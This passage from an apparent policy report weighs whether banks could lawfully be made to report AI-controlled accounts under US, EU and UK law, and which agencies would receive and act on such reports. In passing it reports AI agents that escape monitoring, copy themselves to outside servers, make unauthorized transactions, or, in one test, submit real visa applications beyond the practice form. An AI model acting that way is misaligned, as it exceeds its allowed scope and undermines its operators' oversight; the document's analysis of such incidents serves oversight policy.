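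Courts have been more willing to uphold ownership reporting. In March 2024 a district court in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 16 December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that the appeals court upheld the Act both as a regulation of commerce and under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 5 October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). It refused a second petition, from the National Federation of Independent Business, at the same time, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026).

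The refusals leave the Eleventh Circuit's judgment in force but do not mean that the justices agreed with it. Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled* describes the claims as facial challenges, which attack the Act as a whole. A company could still argue that reporting was unreasonable in its own case. The Act also required companies to report who owned them, which is less intrusive than requiring them to report what they bought.

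### Necessity and proportionality in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights only if it defines the limit, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a recognised public aim. The Court of Justice asks how serious the interference is and whether the measure can achieve its aim, then whether a less intrusive measure would work as well and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. EU law has no third-party doctrine, so a customer keeps these rights in information she has given to her bank.

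In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of communications, but not their content, for six months to two years. The Court accepted that these records could help fight serious crime. But the directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access.

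A duty to report AI-controlled accounts would affect far fewer people, but it would share the main fault, because almost everyone it covered would be an honest customer whose account had no known link with any danger. Later rulings give governments more freedom to act when national security is at stake. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed states to order general retention of communications data if they faced a serious threat that was "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

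*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) offers more support for a reporting duty. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send passengers' details to the authorities, who compare them with databases and risk criteria. The Court upheld the directive even though airlines report every passenger on the flights it covers, but only by reading it narrowly. The authorities may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel. The directive let them keep the data for five years, but the Court held that after six months they may keep it only for passengers whom objective evidence connects with a risk of such crimes. A state may cover all flights within the EU only if it faces a real terrorist threat; otherwise it must select particular routes.

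The judgment is also relevant to how banks would find AI-controlled accounts. The Court did not allow the authorities to use self-learning systems that change their own criteria, and it required a person to check each match. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 such checks had cleared at least five of every six people the automated process had identified. If a bank's software were wrong as often, and the bank reported all 600 accounts that the software flagged as AI-controlled, at least 500 of the reports would concern people who ran their own accounts. The restrictions apply to passenger data, not banks, but a judge would probably ask for similar safeguards.

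The Court has been stricter about access by the general public. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), it struck down a rule that let anyone look up companies' beneficial owners. It held that public access seriously interfered with private life and was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. The registers remained, and the authorities and banks checking their customers could still use them. A register of AI systems and their accountable people would therefore be legally safer if only those bodies could search it.

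### Data-protection law and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, would not by itself prevent a reporting duty. A bank needs a legal basis for using personal data, and Article 6 accepts a legal obligation as one, so the bank would not need the customer's consent. But the law that creates the obligation must serve a public interest and be proportionate to it, as the Charter also requires.

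A voluntary report would be harder to justify. The bank would probably have to rely on its own or someone else's "legitimate interests" and weigh them against the customer's rights. Suspected fraud can outweigh privacy, but a bank that suspects no offence has a much weaker case.

The UK kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but no longer applies the Charter. Its courts instead apply the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive one would do, and whether the result is fair overall. This test resembles the EU's, but its results may be more favourable to the government. In *G.S.B. v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that bank details are part of private life but allowed Switzerland to send a customer's details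 to the American tax authorities. The court gave the state wide discretion because the information was purely financial.

British courts also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with the Convention, but it stays in force unless Parliament changes it. They can quash ministers' regulations, so a reporting duty would be safer in an Act.

### Whose rights are at stake?

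The AI has no privacy rights in any of these systems. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", and the GDPR protects natural persons. Registering the AI as a company would change little in Europe, because the GDPR does not protect data about companies as such. In the US, a company can object to an unreasonable search of its own papers, though it has less protection than an individual.

The people around the AI do have rights. In version A of the maintenance business, a report would expose the owner's income and suppliers. In version B, it would concern the signatory. If the false name in version C belongs to a real person, the report could connect her with a business she has never heard of. European law would let her ask for a correction, subject to limits that protect investigations.

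The 25 clients are also affected, because a list of payments shows who bought maintenance and for how much. An American client would have little basis to object, since under *Miller* it has no protected interest in another firm's bank records. A self-employed European client could rely on the GDPR, but a limited company generally could not.

A court would assess the reporting rule by its effect on everyone it covers, even if a government argued that a report on a truly ownerless AI harms nobody. That argument is nearly right for a single ownerless account, leaving aside the AI's clients, but a bank often cannot know whether an account is ownerless until it has examined it.

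### Would an American duty be valid?

The government could cite *Miller* to argue that customers have no protected interest and *Shultz* to argue that the burden on banks is reasonable. It could add that American firms already report many lawful payments without suspecting wrongdoing. *Shultz* mentions tax reports on dividends, customers' gains from securities and interest on bank deposits. A duty limited to accounts that spend more than $10,000 a month and have no accountable person would cover far fewer people than any of these reports do.

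An opponent would reply that those reports help to collect a tax that somebody may owe, and that *Shultz* depended on a link between large cash transactions and wrongdoing. A rule on lawful earnings lacks that link, because it applies even if the bank is sure that all the money was earned lawfully. The $10,000 figure is also no longer "abnormally large". In 1974 that sum had the buying power of more than $60,000 today, well above the maintenance business's monthly cloud bill of $28,000. Officials would also receive the report without a judge's approval, which was Powell's concern.

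The government has the better argument under present law, provided that Congress passes a statute and collects evidence of the danger first. *Morton Salt* requires only that a demand for records be within the agency's authority, reasonably clear and relevant to its purpose. The biggest risk to the reporting duty is that the Supreme Court might extend *Chatrie* to bank records. Courts would then give customers' privacy much more weight, and showing that the records are relevant would probably not be enough.

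Two other amendments could limit the details. The Fifth Amendment protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. If Congress made it an offence to run an unregistered AI, a signatory who had to tell his bank about one would be confessing to a crime. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that a gambler could not be punished for refusing to register when registration would expose him to prosecution. Congress could reduce this problem by barring prosecutors from using the signatory's answers against him.

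The First Amendment protects people's freedom to associate privately. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors because the state had not tailored it narrowly enough. A report that listed everyone who paid an AI working for a political group would be open to a similar challenge.

### Would a European duty be valid?

Supporters could point out that *Ligue des droits humains* allowed the authorities to collect data on passengers whom nobody suspected. EU countries already exchange the balances of accounts held by each other's residents for tax purposes. A report about a business account reveals less about private life than years of phone records. Supporters could also argue that governments should not have to wait for an AI to commit a crime if nobody can stop it and it is a danger to the public.

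The Court has generally accepted serious intrusions on people's privacy only for aims such as fighting serious crime or protecting national security. A government would have to argue that an AI's independent income is a foreseeable threat to national security, and so far there is little evidence that it is.

The government would also find it hard to show that no less intrusive alternative would work. A bank could record in its own files that software runs an account and answer if the FIU asked about that customer. The FIU would then see far fewer innocent people's data. Supporters of mandatory reporting would have to show that this fails because the FIU cannot ask about an AI it has never heard of. That is a good argument when no accountable person is behind the account, but not in version A, where the bank can phone the owner.

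A general duty to report AI-controlled accounts would therefore probably fail under the Charter. A duty limited to large accounts that no human is responsible for has a reasonable chance of surviving if the government can produce evidence that such accounts exist and are dangerous.

### Safeguards that would help

Narrow scope matters most. The model clause for the BSA already leaves out owners who supervise their AI, so it would be easier to defend than a threshold report on all software-run accounts. Legislators could narrow it further by excluding personal accounts, whose payments reveal the most about the holder.

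Legislatures could easily limit retention, for example by requiring an FIU to delete a report after 18 months unless an analyst had found a specific reason to keep it. The six-month limit in *Ligue des droits humains* would be too short for annual reports, because the FIU needs to compare one year's report with the next.

Limits on how reports are used are a bigger change in the US, where many agencies can search FinCEN's reports. If Congress justified the reporting duty by the danger of uncontrolled AI, it could keep these reports in a separate database and bar routine searches for unpaid tax or immigration offences. Otherwise, opponents could argue that the stated danger was a pretext for gathering data on lawful businesses.

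A legislature could require an independent body to approve any request for an account's full payment history. American law also offers some support for this in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), where the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The legislature could also make the reporting duty expire after three years unless a public review found that the reports had identified AI systems beyond human control. An expiry date would suit the present lack of evidence and give a court a reason to accept a rule that the government could not yet fully justify.

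These safeguards can make slow accumulation harder to trace. The maintenance business adds $12,000 a month to its balance, so an FIU that deleted its reports after 18 months would lose its record of how the first $216,000 had built up. An analyst could ask to keep the reports, but she would need a reason, and steady growth from honest work might not be enough.

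## Which agency should receive and act on the reports?

No existing agency could do the whole job. National financial intelligence units (FIUs) can receive banks' reports, keep them secret and exchange them with other countries, but they have little skill in judging AI systems. AI institutes have that skill but no general right to see bank data. The most workable design would be for the FIU to collect the reports, with a new law allowing it to pass selected ones to an AI body. The law would also have to give somebody the power to act, because no US agency can freeze an AI's money or order a shutdown merely because nobody controls the AI.

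### What the agency would have to do

If Congress adopted the model clause and the bank in version B reported the maintenance business, an analyst would look for other reports about the signatory, then try to find out what software was running the account and whether it was dangerous. She could not tell from the payments, because a harmless program and a system that had escaped from its developer could produce identical bank statements. She would need to know which model the software used, what its instructions were and whether it was making copies of itself.

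If the AI was dangerous, the agency would have to hold its money, cut off its computing, or both. The agency would have to work secretly, since an AI that learned of the inquiry could move its reserve. It would also need help from abroad if the cloud company or one of the AI's copies was in another country.

The table rates each candidate on these tasks, assuming that the AI's income is lawful.

| Agency | Access to bank reports | Skill in judging AI | Power to stop the money or the system | Secrecy | Links abroad |
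|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN (US) | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| FBI (US) | Strong | Partial | Weak without a suspected offence | Strong | Strong |
| Commerce Department's AI centre (US) | Weak | Strong | None | Partial | Partial |
| CISA (US) | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Weak | Partial | None of its own | Partial | Weak |
| National Crime Agency's FIU (UK) | Strong | Weak | Weak without a suspected offence | Strong | Strong |
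| AI Security Institute (UK) | Weak | Strong | None | Partial | Partial |
| National FIUs (EU) | Strong | Weak | Weak without a suspected offence | Strong | Strong |
| AMLA (EU) | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| AI Office (EU) | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |

### The American candidates

Section 310 of Title 31 sets FinCEN's duties, which include running a data service for other agencies and working with foreign financial intelligence units. FinCEN can fine a bank that breaks the Bank Secrecy Act, but it has no general power to freeze a customer's account.

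The FBI can search FinCEN's reports and investigate both crimes and threats to national security. It can seize money with a judge's approval, but only if the money is connected with an offence. In November the Justice Department announced a task force, which includes FBI representatives, to coordinate its AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum concerns foreign states, criminal organisations and others who use AI unlawfully. An honest AI with no owner is not an obvious target of the task force.

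The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the best American candidate for judging whether a system is dangerous, but it cannot compel anyone to hand over a model or a customer's records. It tests advanced models, mostly by agreement with their developers, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes its part in developing standards and response frameworks. CAISSI was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that on 29 September President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", without changing the legal definition.

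CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, helps the government and operators of critical infrastructure defend their computers. It would be useful if an AI were breaking into other people's systems, but the maintenance business does not do this.

The Super Intelligence Force has the highest political rank, but its powers are the least certain. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Trump did not say what powers it would have when he announced it on 4 October (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October, and Stan (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026) reports that it then had 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That makes the deadline about 12 February 2027. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new laws or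 rules were discussed at its first meeting.

Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*), so the Force is best understood as a coordinating committee. It could still bring the right people together, because its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is responsible for FinCEN (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A U.S. Senate bill would deny the Director of National Intelligence "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers". If it became law, Clayton's office would be poorly suited to hold a power to freeze accounts.

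### The British and European candidates

The UK's FIU has an advantage over FinCEN because it is part of the National Crime Agency, which has its own investigators. The agency can hold up a suspicious payment by refusing consent and can ask a court to freeze an account, but both powers depend on suspected crime. The AI Security Institute's account of agents inventing false identities showed that it has the technical skill, but it has no statutory powers and works largely through agreements with developers.

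The 2024 directive that accompanies the EU's new Regulation will let national FIUs suspend a transaction for up to ten working days and an account for up to five, but again only on suspicion of crime. AMLA supports joint analyses by several FIUs and will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial firms from 2028, but it will not receive banks' suspicion reports itself.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand information from a model's provider, evaluate the model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No other candidate agency has a power so close to shutting an AI down, but this power is directed at the company that supplies the model. Withdrawing a model used by thousands of customers would be a drastic way to stop one maintenance business, and it might not stop a copy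 already running on rented hardware.

### Sharing SARs with an AI agency

Section 5319 of Title 31 requires the Treasury to give BSA reports to agencies that request them for purposes consistent with the BSA, including intelligence agencies and state bank supervisors. Treasury regulations generally require a written request that states a criminal, tax or regulatory purpose and an official need. CAISSI is part of a federal department, so the statute doesn't exclude it by name. But CAISSI would struggle to state a qualifying purpose, because it doesn't prosecute, tax or regulate anyone. Calling its work a risk assessment would not help much, because the only risks the BSA's purposes cover are those of financial crime.

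The National Security Agency has its own AI security centre and is on the statutory list as an intelligence agency. But it would face a similar obstacle, because the BSA's intelligence purpose is limited to terrorism.

Officials who hold a SAR may not reveal it, or even that it exists, except as their official duties under the BSA require, and an unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. A FinCEN analyst who forwarded the report on version B to an engineer at CAISSI to get an opinion could be breaking the law. She could describe the pattern without identifying details, but then the engineer could not find out what was running. The FBI can share a report more freely, but only when it suspects an offence, since it may need an expert's help to investigate.

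Congress could remove the obstacle by naming CAISSI in section 5319 and adding the study of AI systems beyond human control to the permitted purposes. It widened the list in 2001 to include intelligence agencies. Canada's security disclosures are a model for a separate test of this kind.

### Exchanges between FIUs

Financial intelligence units (FIUs) share information through the Egmont Group, a network founded in 1995 that now has more than 170 members. The group runs a secure communications system and sets principles for its members, but it holds no central database of reports. An FIU that wants information sends a request explaining the case and the suspected link to laundering, a predicate offence or terrorist financing. An FIU can also send information without being asked. In either case, the recipient may use the information only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's consent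 to pass it on.

Suppose the cloud company in version B is Irish and FinCEN wants to know who else pays for the same servers. If FinCEN suspects that the signatory lent his account to criminals, it can ask Ireland's FIU. If it suspects only that nobody controls the AI, it has no laundering case to describe, and the Irish FIU could refuse. Even if the Irish FIU answered, FinCEN could not give the answer to CAISSI without permission. A new American law would not remove these limits. FinCEN would need agreements with individual FIUs, or FATF and the Egmont Group would have to accept AI control as a reason for exchange.

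AI institutes have their own international contacts, mainly for comparing tests and research methods. Those contacts don't give them a way to obtain foreign bank records.

### Incident reports from AI developers

Governments have begun to require reports from the companies that build AI. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must warn an authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

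New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and crypto firms and can see SARs for that purpose. The department is the closest the US has to a single agency that sees both kinds of report, although the limits on using SARs would still apply. In the EU, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act defines these incidents by harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

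Earning $40,000 a month from satisfied clients is none of these things. The laws also apply to the developer, who may know little about the business. If the maintenance AI used a commercial model through an ordinary subscription, the developer would see requests to fix code but not the bank balance. If it ran an openly available model on rented computers, the developer might see nothing.

There is no equivalent federal duty. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches and similar incidents. On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which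 an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, and gives "unauthorized financial transactions" as an example.

That definition would cover a company's agent that secretly opened an account and began trading, but not an Automaton that earned money to cover its own costs because its developer told it to. Even after a genuine incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should first make their legally required reports, including those to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the National Security Agency.

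Developers see some things that banks cannot. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. No payment record would have revealed this, but Anthropic reported it to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

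Voluntary disclosure can be slow and incomplete. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites the security company Manifold's count of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, long enough for the maintenance AI to save nearly $28,000. The count excludes undisclosed incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 incidents public (Infobae). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

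In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames recent failures on badly built test environments and suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. If that is the cause, reports from developers would help fix it. They would do much less about an AI that somebody deliberately set up to support itself.

### The Financial Stability Board's proposals

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, proposes 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI (FSB, 2026). Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that these include limits on what the institutions' own agents may do, human approval for transactions above certain amounts, and staff-management controls that treat agents as "synthetic employees".

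The practices are non-binding and cover only AI that a firm uses itself, not an agent that is the firm's customer. The approval rule would be useful if banks applied it to customers. Version A's owner could approve the $28,000 monthly cloud bill in seconds, while version B's absent signatory would miss the request. The signatory could also hand the approval to the AI along with his password, so the bank would need a check that software could not pass.

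### One agency or two?

The simplest design is for the FIU (FinCEN in the US) to both receive and act on the reports. Banks already report there, the secrecy rules are in place, and keeping the data in one office reduces the privacy problems of sharing it. FinCEN could hire engineers or borrow them from CAISSI, and they would work under FinCEN's rules. But a small team inside an agency devoted to financial crime would struggle to get attention, and it would still see only payments, such as cloud bills, which don't give an engineer enough information to judge a model.

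The opposite design sends the reports straight to an AI agency. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a similar system for developers, who would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then investigate the cause and coordinate emergency containment. Such an agency would understand a bank's report much better than FinCEN would, but it would have to build a secure system for financial data and would not be a member of the Egmont Group. In version C, the bank would have to report the false name to FinCEN and the AI to the AI agency.

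Giving this job to CAISI or the AI Security Institute has another drawback. Both rely on developers voluntarily letting them test models, and some developers would be less open with a body that could act against their customers. Powers to compel cooperation could replace the voluntary agreements, but they would make either body a regulator.

The third design is better than the other two. FinCEN would receive the report on version B, check it against its other reports and send CAISSI the payments to cloud and model suppliers, the login records and any linked wallets. It could leave out the 25 clients' names. CAISSI would then have perhaps 30 days to say whether the system looked dangerous. CAISSI could also pass information to FinCEN. If a developer reported that a model had copied itself to outside servers in March, FinCEN could search for accounts that began paying for those servers in April.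 Neither the developer that knew a system was missing nor the bank that saw a business growing could make that connection alone.

The gateway would still be of little use unless CAISSI had the power to investigate. CAISSI would need to ask the cloud company what was running on its machines, but federal privacy law restricts what such companies may tell the government without legal process, except in emergencies. Asking might also reveal that a SAR existed, so the law should let CAISSI ask the Justice Department to obtain a court order that forbids the company to tell its customer.

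The Justice Department could also apply to freeze the account briefly. Ten working days is a reasonable starting point, and the department would have to show evidence of danger to extend the freeze. Freezing lawful money when no offence is suspected would be a new kind of power in American law, and harder to justify than requiring a report. A freeze should require proof about the particular AI system, because an AI's control of an account is not in itself evidence of danger.

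A fair objection to using two agencies is that each may wait for the other to act. They also answer to different departments, FinCEN to the Treasury and CAISSI to Commerce. A statute could reduce the risk of inaction by making FinCEN responsible for every case until FinCEN closes it or sends it to the Justice Department.

The UK could use the same arrangement between the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute, if Parliament gave the institute a statutory role. The EU's version would be more complicated because the EU has 27 national FIUs and one AI Office. AMLA could combine the FIUs' reports and pass on a single analysis, so the AI Office wouldn't have to deal with each FIU separately.

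This would be an elaborate system for a problem with no documented case of any size. The US could start by lending a few CAISSI engineers to FinCEN to look for signs of AI control in the SARs that banks already file about suspected crimes. If they found nothing in two years, Congress would have a good reason not to build the gateway.
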